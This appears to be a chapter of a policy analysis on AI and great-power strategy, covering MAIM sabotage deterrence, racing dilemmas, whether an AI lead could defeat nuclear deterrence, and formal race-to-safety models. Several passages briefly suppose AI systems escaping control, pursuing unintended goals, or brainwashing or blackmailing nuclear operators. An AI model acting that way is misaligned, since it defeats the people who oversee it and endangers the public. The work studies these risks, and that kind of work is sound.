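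*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges a rival's options as an escalation ladder, from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for escalating gradually. The leading state gets several chances to back down, and the attacker, who can't know beforehand how well the milder measures will work, finds out whether it needs the harsher ones.

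Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect deterrence through sabotage to be stable unless governments work to maintain it. They want each side to say which projects it would treat as threats and how it might respond. They also want data centres built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots. Inspections, eventually aided by AI, would replace some spying.

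Hendrycks and Khoja also want both sides to stay vulnerable, and advise governments not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could take as a drastic escalation. The superpowers accepted a similar idea in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a state that felt safe from retaliation would be more dangerous to the other. Applied to AI, the idea conflicts directly with Aschenbrenner's call to lock down the laboratories. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could spy on a project or disrupt it with a cyberattack instead of using missiles. But security weaknesses left for Chinese intelligence may also let in criminals, and *Superintelligence Strategy* elsewhere recommends keeping powerful AI away from them.

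The standoff is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold off a rush to superintelligence for some years, until governments can build something they can verify.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier, by a different route, in *The Manhattan Trap*. They ask what would happen if two beliefs that an advocate of racing must already hold were true: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They don't defend either belief.

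China would then regard an American project much as Americans would regard a Chinese one. It might well prefer a limited attack, which has some chance of staying limited, to lasting subjection. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

- China might not have noticed what superintelligence means. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to hurry.
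- The United States might hide its progress. This is unlikely to work, because rivals can watch energy use, supply chains, construction and the movements of researchers.
- China might think it has a good chance of winning. That requires a very close race in which both sides put nearly everything into speed, so the leader has no spare time for safety.

The United States cannot keep its lead if China can steal its research, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack the project. Tighter security might also make an attack easier, because it would probably concentrate the project in fewer places. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve too quickly for others to respond, which also leaves researchers very little time to learn to control it. The few people who commanded such a system could also use it against their own country's institutions, a concern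 similar to Fearon's about accountability.

The first of the three exits is more open than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A government might race now because it expects its rival to take three years to react, and use that time to get ahead. The trap also applies less to anyone who wants an AI lead for ordinary reasons, such as finding software flaws before an enemy does. Katzke and Futerman accept this second point, and say that a country can seek a general advantage in technology without racing to superintelligence.

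They model the choice between racing and holding back as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers restraint if the other is restrained but would race if the other raced. In their illustrative numbers (read in the way that fits their argument), each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, so even rather poor verification might be enough to make holding back the better choice.

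That result depends heavily on the figure of 2. This figure assumes that a country which won the race alone would gain very little, because it would probably face war, an AI it could not control, or tyranny at home. If a lone winner gets 9 instead, p has to be above one half. If it gets 12, racing is always better and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the winner would probably survive and use its power well can therefore accept all of Katzke and Futerman's reasoning about states and still want to race.

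### Three claims that could fail separately

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and the original paper does not always distinguish the two. Wildeford and Delaney complained about this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* in April 2025. In a reply below their essay, someone speaking for the paper conceded that the paper could have been clearer.

Delaney later broke the forecast into three claims, with the United States as the leader. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. The second is that this expectation will lead China to carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. He puts the chance that all three are true at about one in four.

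The claims affect one another. If China expects the United States to hit back hard, it is less likely to attack. If Washington expects both an attack and its own retreat, it may decide not to race, or not to race visibly, and MAIM would then work without any sabotage. Still, many objections to MAIM weaken only one of the claims. Similarly, a strong case that China would try to stop an American project does little to show that the Americans would let it.

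To judge whether such a standoff is desirable, Delaney compares a MAIM crisis that ends in nuclear war, one that ends in a long joint slowdown, and an American race that China does not resist. Someone who thinks researchers can't make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some danger of war to get one, and would put data centres in remote places and leave them exposed. Someone who thinks a long pause probably isn't needed, and who would hate to share the future with the Chinese government, may prefer the race, and would fortify the data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

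### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work. They judge that AI sabotage clearly lacks four of them, including an obvious trigger and a shared understanding of the rules, and they doubt the other three. The main differences are these:

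| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the deterrent threatens | The attacker's whole country | An AI project, with wider hostilities in reserve |
| When a state must act on the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's AI becomes dominant |
| Whether it can see the trigger | Usually, because a missile attack is hard to hide | Only in part, because progress is gradual and often secret |
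| Whether the victim can rebuild | Not in time to matter | Probably, after a delay |
| Whether it must know who attacked | Yes, to retaliate against the right country | No, because the project suffers whoever did it |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are applying the wrong test. MAD works by retaliation, whereas MAIM works by stopping a project before it is finished. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if the victim never learns who carried it out. They call this preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. (In Fearon's terms it is preventive.)

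The reply is fair about attribution and second-strike forces, but it does not address timing. A government that is unsure whether it is under attack can wait under MAD because its missile submarines would survive an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to act on an estimate or risk losing its chance to act. The comparison with Iran also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, the risk of nuclear retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

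Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his account, the nuclear peace held because neither superpower could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. He prefers mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also see resilience as a source of stability.

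### Seeing the thing to be stopped

A follower that relies on sabotage has to know when to use it, and Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025, in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits). Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres and estimate computing power, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model showed this in January 2025, when it surprised senior officials in Washington by needing much less infrastructure than comparable American models.

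Either country could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and American analysts might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and prompt an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new kind of model until it was too late. Arnold also points out that a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it, so the surveillance MAIM requires would look like an attempt to catch up. A government that feared sabotage would also have good reason to make its progress look slower than it was.

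Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards inspections, which few would accept without a strong reason. MIRI finds this circular because China can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it needs the threat to get the inspections that would reveal them. MIRI thinks China could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the AI project, but that would be a much more dangerous kind of blackmail.

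A threat of sabotage based on incomplete knowledge can still worry its target, and lax security at American laboratories probably lets China see a good deal of their work already. But according to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are likely to be much harder to penetrate, apart from what they reveal by publishing their models. If so, China would be acting on fairly good information and the United States on guesses, so deterrence would not be very mutual.

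### When sabotage only buys time

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined leader. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and move work to other sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two series of strategy games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both projects slowed, but neither stopped. Katzke and Futerman cite a different war game in which the players who fell behind regularly escalated to direct military conflict, so games are weak evidence of how far the follower would go.

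In one of the first critiques, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raise a more basic difficulty. The threat of sabotage gives a leader little reason to stop, because stopping loses the project for certain, while continuing loses it only if the sabotage works. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the leader and that sabotage would prevent it four times in five. Before counting any harm from failure, racing is still worth 20 on average, and stopping is worth nothing. Since the leader would suffer that harm only four times in five, the threat deters only if the wasted money, damage or risk of war from a failed attempt amounts to more than 25. MIRI allows that a risk-averse leader might be easier to deter, because the high chance of losing an enormous investment could put it off.

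Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. That state would have to move resources from research to self-protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, such as a recursion. If it ignored repeated small attacks and turned down every offer of talks, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". Delaney adds that a leading state might stop trusting its AI with military work if it suspected a rival had tampered with the system.

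This argument is partly persuasive, because a six-month delay is valuable if governments use it to negotiate or improve safety. But the "next steps" would add nothing unless they were harsher than sabotaging the project. MIRI describes this as a slide from deterrence by *denial*, in which the leader expects its attempt to fail, to deterrence by *punishment*, in which the attacker makes it suffer for trying. Punishment might be strong enough to work, but it's also much more likely to start a war. Mazarr recounts that his critique with Rehman and Mueller argued that neither country can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

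### A line that a leader can approach slowly

Hendrycks offers one fairly specific red line, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI thinks this is too late. Some forecasters expect recursive AI improvement to run so quickly that rivals would have no time to notice and respond. The line is also easy to approach in small steps, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. If AI takes over a little more of the research each month, no single month gives China a good reason to attack.

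Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably visible, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. No government is known to have attacked a data centre in response. This doesn't refute Hendrycks, who draws the line at full automation, but it shows how a leader could get quite near that line without any single event that looked like crossing it.

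Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws forbid "unreasonable" conduct without listing every case. If verbal warnings fail, a rival can use a first, mild act of sabotage to warn the leading state that it has gone too far.

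These examples are weaker than they look because they involve events that would be obvious. The United States leaves unclear how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear reply, but everyone would notice a nationwide blackout. Similarly, Washington leaves unclear how it would respond to an invasion of Taiwan, which is MIRI's example, but the invasion itself would be unmistakable. With a recursion, the two governments could disagree about whether it had happened at all. Mild sabotage might help them resolve that disagreement, provided the victim could tell it was a message and not an ordinary theft or the start of a war.

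MIRI would move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power. Inspectors could check these far more easily than how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI. But governments would then have to give up some useful AI as well as the dangerous kind, which *Superintelligence Strategy* was meant to avoid.

### Whether the threat would cause the war

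Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that the two countries would study each other's laboratories with something close to paranoia, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In a scenario described in AI Frontiers, the American government expects China to attack if Chinese leaders believe the United States is close to superintelligence, so it decides to attack China's projects first. China can reason the same way and attack even sooner. This could happen even if neither country wanted a war or was close to superintelligence.

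The leader can also try to deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In their alternative strategy, the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and hides its progress. They admit that this is risky, but don't think it is obviously worse than a version of MAIM without agreed rules. According to the reply beneath their essay, a threat of all-out retaliation is plausible and could work, but is destabilizing.

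Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression. They see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor, and the threat to sabotage it as an attempt to preserve a balance. They expect norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think rivals would consider sabotage even if no one had written about it, so an agreed escalation ladder can only reduce tension.

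MAIM's defenders are probably right that the temptation to sabotage a rival's project would exist without a declared policy. A government that expected to lose everything would consider its options, and the American decision to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba shows that it might accept great danger. But a declared policy of sabotage isn't necessarily safer than an undeclared temptation. A policy brings plans and budgets, and perhaps people whose job is to recommend using them. It also makes it harder for a president to let a rival's suspicious project pass, because the threat would then look like a bluff. The better argument for MAIM is that it would add measures such as talks about thresholds and inspections. These could reduce misunderstanding, though governments could adopt most of them without threatening anyone's data centres.

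### Whether a close follower makes the threat more credible

A close follower gains more from delaying the leader than a distant one does. If sabotage set the leader back six months while the follower's own work continued, a follower that had been three months behind would be three months ahead. One that had been two years behind would still trail by 18 months, and would have to attack repeatedly or do far more damage to take the lead. The objection that sabotage only delays the leader therefore applies mostly to distant followers. A near-peer is also more likely to understand what it sees inside a rival's laboratory, because it is working on the same problems.

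A near-peer such as China has less reason to attack, though. Delaney points out that if China were confident of following quickly, it would not expect the United States to dominate it and so would have no need for sabotage. Stealing models might be enough to keep the gap small. A near-peer also has valuable data centres that the leader could hit in return. Russia has less to lose from such retaliation and little hope of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries in its position might turn to preventive war if they could neither disrupt the leader's project nor steal from it.

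This comfort lasts only while the follower expects to stay close. As the reply to Wildeford and Delaney points out, a recursion could turn a small time lag into a large gap in capability. If growth rose from fourfold to ten-thousandfold a year, a leader three months ahead would be ten times as capable as the follower, up from 1.4 times. China also has fewer advanced chips, so it might fall behind during a recursion even if it had stolen the same model.

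The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible when a near-peer comes to believe that it is about to be left behind, because it can still profit from a short delay and now has a motive to cause one. But this is also when the leader would find an attack hardest to accept as self-defence, because the attack would give its rival the lead. Delaney argues that China would have to offer to slow its own AI at the same time. He expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

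## The case that a lead in AI will not overturn deterrence

Both the plan to pull far ahead in AI and the threat to sabotage anyone who tries rest on the assumption that a large enough lead would let one nuclear-armed state dictate to another. If that is wrong, the leader has less to gain and the follower has much less reason to attack.

Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, that a lead in AI will not overturn deterrence. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, and intends his argument to cover that whole range. Aschenbrenner takes nearly the opposite view in *Situational Awareness*, where he writes that superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that new weapons and defences would "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria".

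### Why a poor country can resist a rich one

Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary both because they are so powerful and because a state can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country could not have held off a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's missiles are now enough to deter an invasion, provided some would survive a first strike. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this has not helped it make the Kim government give up its weapons.

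Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government that cares more about the outcome can outbid a more powerful one. AI might give the leader a large advantage in conventional war, but the follower could still destroy the leader's cities with nuclear weapons.

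The leader could escape the auction only by destroying the follower's nuclear weapons, cutting them off from the people who can order their use, or shooting down the missiles after launch. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these three routes in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

### Finding every weapon at once

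A disarming strike would have to hit submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, bombers and any hidden stocks at almost the same moment. AI would help mostly by combining faint signals from many sensors. These might include sonar, detectors that register how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, and satellite radar that can sometimes pick up a submarine's wake. Fleets of underwater drones could patrol continuously and pass on what they found.

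Winter-Levy thinks submarines will still be very hard to find. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Radar barely penetrates seawater, only low-frequency sound travels far in it, and the oceans are getting noisier as shipping grows. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. Defenders can also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China mostly keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans ever became transparent, the two countries could move their submarines to Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. On land, mobile launchers can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and their owners can surround them with decoys.

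The attacker would need to be almost certain of success. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so Winter-Levy thinks that missing even one submarine would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. The table gives the chance that no weapon survives, assuming that the outcome for each target is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | None of 10 survives | None of 100 survives |
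|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and each outcome is independent, the chance that at least one weapon survives is about 63%. In reality the outcomes would not be independent. If the follower had built a kind of decoy that the leader's AI did not recognise, dozens of launchers might survive together.

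The leader would also have to know how likely a disarming strike was to succeed. Fearon points out that the operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. Engineers can correct faults in a national air traffic system because it runs every day, but a disarming strike happens once. Simulations would rest on assumptions about the follower's forces that the leader could not check. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply accept an AI system's claim to know with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

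Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war makes the stronger claim that merging the sensor data for such a strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a useful time. This is probably too strong to serve as a guarantee, because mathematical results of this kind usually concern the hardest cases, and a small navy with predictable habits might be an easier one. But the defender can make the problem harder by adding cheap decoys.

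Part of a deterrent can nevertheless become vulnerable for years. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union could still rely on its land-based missiles. A country that keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, as Britain does, would have no such backup.

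### Cutting the order to fire

The country leading in AI might attack the networks that carry its rival's launch orders rather than the weapons themselves. It would have to cut every route to every launcher. Because the effect would be temporary, it would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the rival's government before anyone repaired the damage. It would also need to know that the attack had worked, but even if a network stopped transmitting, it could not be sure that no order had got through.

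The usual countermeasure is an *air gap*, which keeps a system physically disconnected from outside networks. Fearon would combine stricter air gaps with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive machines. The missiles can run on technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise, and nobody can hack the weapons directly because they are not on a network. Fearon admits that air gaps would not help if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system. He has no answer to that, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five worst problems.

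AI has improved very quickly at the kind of work such an attack would need. Fearon's chapter appeared in September 2025. Mythos Preview followed seven months later, and Firefox's developers used it to fix security bugs at more than twelve times the previous year's average rate. The people who protect command networks can't assume a system is safe now because it was safe last year.

Firefox is an easier target, though. Its code is public, its developers were cooperating, and the model could test its ideas on a working copy. An outsider attacking a missile command network would have none of these advantages. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that AI could well undermine deterrence, but he also considers it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. (*Launch on warning* means firing back when sensors detect incoming missiles,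 before any land.) He expects attackers to use newly discovered flaws to delay or confuse the system, or to make its operators trust it less. That would not disarm anyone on its own, though it might help an attacker who had already found nearly every weapon.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence is the hardest of the three routes if the leader relies on it alone, because one missile that gets through can destroy a city. The follower can build more missiles, add decoys, or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also avoid missiles altogether. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon adds that governments have never managed to keep drugs out, so a leader could not count on keeping out a small smuggled bomb. As with a disarming strike, nobody could test a whole missile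 defence system under realistic conditions before relying on it.

Defences are much more useful after a first strike. Suppose the follower has 100 launchers with one warhead each, the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and its defences stop nine in ten of the warheads that are left. The defences raise the chance that no warhead lands from 37% to 90%. A cautious government would still not accept a one-in-ten chance of losing a city, and if a single submarine with 200 warheads survived, about 20 of them would be expected to get through. Even so, several imperfect systems together can threaten a deterrent that none of them could overcome alone, and Fearon's chapter mostly covers them one at a time.

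### From a better model to a stronger country

All of this needs hardware, trained people and organisations that can use them. Ding's doubts about quick military adoption rest on his study of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its invention to wide use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examines more than ten general-purpose technologies and finds that they all spread slowly. He writes in ChinAI that electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons.

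Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, said in an interview that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the armed forces absorb it (quoted in Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, *AI and International Security*, OpenAI, 2026). He compared an army that can't absorb it to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut.

A country that absorbs AI well must still turn it into a particular kind of power. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) proposes five ways AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give one country more influence over what the world reads and watches, or provide new military capabilities. It could also escape control on a large scale or act on goals its makers did not intend. Finally, it could have political effects that follow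 from the other four.

Two of these mechanisms could easily weaken the country that gets AGI first. A loss of control would probably hurt the leader first, and the leader's society would also be the first to face the political disruption. Partly for this reason, Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the social effects. The other three mechanisms have limits. Fearon argues that faster growth does not give a country the ability to conquer a nuclear-armed state, and he expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and distrustful rather than unite them behind one view. Stokes adds that AGI would have to do valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and that a country could sometimes fail altogether to convert AGI into power.

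The United States and China may also lead in different parts of AI. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that an edge in one part does not automatically bring an edge in the others. American companies make the best models and control far more computing power, but Chinese companies might still lead in spreading cheap, slightly weaker models around the world and in building AI into factories, vehicles and robots. Kahl thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with no overall winner. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy.

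Ding doubts that China would be better than the United States at putting AI to wide use. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's fusion of civilian and military technology lags well behind American practice. He and Kahl disagree about which country would benefit from slow diffusion, but on either view, having the best model would not decide the contest.

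Both arguments would be weaker if AI sped up its own adoption. Ding thinks organisations would still be slow to adopt it, and Fearon gives a reason to agree, because more intelligence doesn't remove the conflicts between people who want different things and keep information from one another. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by such people.

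This describes an army of people well, but it applies less well to one in which AI plans the logistics, writes the software and flies the aircraft, because fewer people then have to agree or learn new habits. The leader might avoid the bottleneck through automation. It would still need a government willing to hand over that much authority to AI, and factories that can build the machines, including the many satellites that a disarming strike requires.

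### One step ahead

The leader in AI faces a rival that is also improving. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI progress as numbered capability levels. An AI that could overwhelm today's defences might not overwhelm defences designed by an AI nearly as good as itself, so dominance might require being at level 30 while the rival is at level 15. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that at some level the leader's AI will dominate everyone below it, including a rival only one level behind.

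Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that many leaders in AI could get very far ahead. If extra computing power brings diminishing returns, moving the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up to it. The follower can also distil or steal the leader's models, or sabotage its project. But they accept that a small lead could grow into a large one if each AI finds better methods for training its successor and these gains do not soon run out.

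The levels are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many separate two models or how many are enough to win. But they help explain why an AI's ability to defeat China's current forces does not show that it could defeat China. When the leader was ready to act, it would face the forces China had by then, and a near-peer would have time to respond to most weapons that take years to build.

### If AI makes weapons cheap

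Pimpale gives the best reply to this case, because he accepts most of its account of the past. He thinks that nuclear forces have survived because destroying them costs too much, and that AI could lower that cost.

Pimpale's central idea is the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles wins easily. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the side with the interceptors wins. Pimpale expects a leader in this position to build several huge projects at once, including a radar satellite network that watches the whole world in any weather, laser satellites that can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear conditions, drones that track the submarines, and tens of thousands of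 interceptors in orbit. More precise missiles with much smaller warheads might also cut the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands, making it easier for a government to contemplate one.

Pimpale's example needs a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's cost, but he forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A few cheap decoys on each missile would then restore the follower's advantage.

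Even a tenfold cut would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that mental work (research, development and administration) makes up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI did all of that for nothing, costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level. The rest of a tenfold cut would have to come from manufacturing. He argues that some of it could, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add to costs. On this evidence, a threefold fall seems quite plausible, but a tenfold fall is much more speculative.

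Pimpale also assumes that the follower's costs stay the same. A follower six months behind would get the same savings six months later. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a disarming capability. If it took three years, a near-peer could spend two and a half of them using equally good AI to build decoys, missiles and quieter submarines. It would probably know it needed to, because other countries can see thousands of satellites and interceptors going into orbit. His argument is therefore weak for a lead of a few months, though it is a serious one if the lead is wide and lasting.

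Some countermeasures are slow, however, even with good AI. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old pace. The last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but sensing would already be 50 years ahead of the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired. The new sensors would still have to be built and deployed. But a navy that takes decades to replace its submarines would have to rely on quicker measures, such as decoys or safer patrol areas, and might face some dangerous years before they worked.

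### Weapons nobody has thought of

The arguments so far concern methods that people can already describe. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" able to outwit any enemy system. Lalwani likewise says that a fast takeoff could change the deterrence calculation, because countermeasures take time.

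Fearon replies that if people may credit a superintelligence with any power that physics permits, no policy can protect anyone, and there is little point in discussing one. He asks instead what a superintelligence could not do. It could not send anything faster than light. It could not predict which line of attack a general would choose by tossing a coin in private, at least until the order went out, or whether the United States and China will fight in 2028, because too many small and invisible events affect the outcome.

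These limits are real but very loose, as Fearon admits. No physical law protects submarines from a detection method that nobody has invented. The better answer is that although the follower could not prepare for a surprise weapon, the leader would also have less evidence than usual that the weapon worked. A government might come to trust an AI that had been right about everything else for years, but attacking would still mean risking its cities on a kind of prediction the AI had never had to make before.

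### What a lead could still win

Nuclear weapons protect little beyond a state's vital interests. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with a large AI lead could win proxy wars much more easily and might start more of them. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

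Fearon agrees that AI could help a country take territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not regard as vital. Better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where the other side can see and hit them. He also thinks that if both sides can penetrate each other's military networks, neither will trust its own systems enough to start a complicated operation; that caution disappears if only one side can do this.

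So the leader could gain a great deal without becoming dominant, and the follower would have less reason to stop it. If Chinese leaders were sure that an American lead could never threaten their deterrent, they would lose most of the motive that Hendrycks attributes to them. Americans would also have less reason to accept dangerous AI in order to be first.

### If leaders believe it anyway

Chinese leaders might not be sure that a disarming strike is impossible, and Mueller's point about expectations implies that fear of one could prompt a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, since few leaders would see enough to gain from one. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Even a small improvement in one side's ability to strike first could make that fear worse.

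The countermeasures that support Fearon's case can be dangerous too. Goldstein and Salib describe governments giving more people the authority to launch, or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. Either would make it harder to disarm a country by killing its leaders, but would also raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Pimpale expects governments to shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning well before any rival finishes the projects he describes.

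Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds that states seem less likely to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed when they have more confidence in their second-strike forces. He considers this judgement tentative because militaries have only begun to use AI. If he is right, the state leading in AI has an interest in its rival's confidence as well as its own, but it would have trouble encouraging that confidence while deploying large numbers of radar satellites and interceptors.

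## What formal models say about close races and safety

Even if nuclear deterrence holds and neither country attacks the other, a close race could still end in disaster if one of them builds an AI that nobody can control. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both expect a narrow gap to make developers less careful. Several researchers have examined this idea with game theory, working out what each competitor would do given what it wants and how it expects a rival who reasons the same way to act. Their models show the conditions under which a narrow gap is dangerous, though they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do. In some of them, a close race is safer than an unequal one.

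### A leader that gives up safety to stay in front

Later work usually starts from the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

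A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *Enmity*, written e, is the share of this value that a team loses when a rival wins safely instead, so a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e to the team. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s₁, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s₁ − D. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so winning is worth s₁ − D to it. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower gets (1 − e)s₁ on average. The follower therefore holds back only if

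s₁ − D ≤ (1 − e)s₁, which simplifies to s₁ ≤ D/e.

The leader can afford a safety level of D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more. If it were any more careful, the follower would take the risk of overtaking it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, which produces these results:

| Gap D | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
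| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

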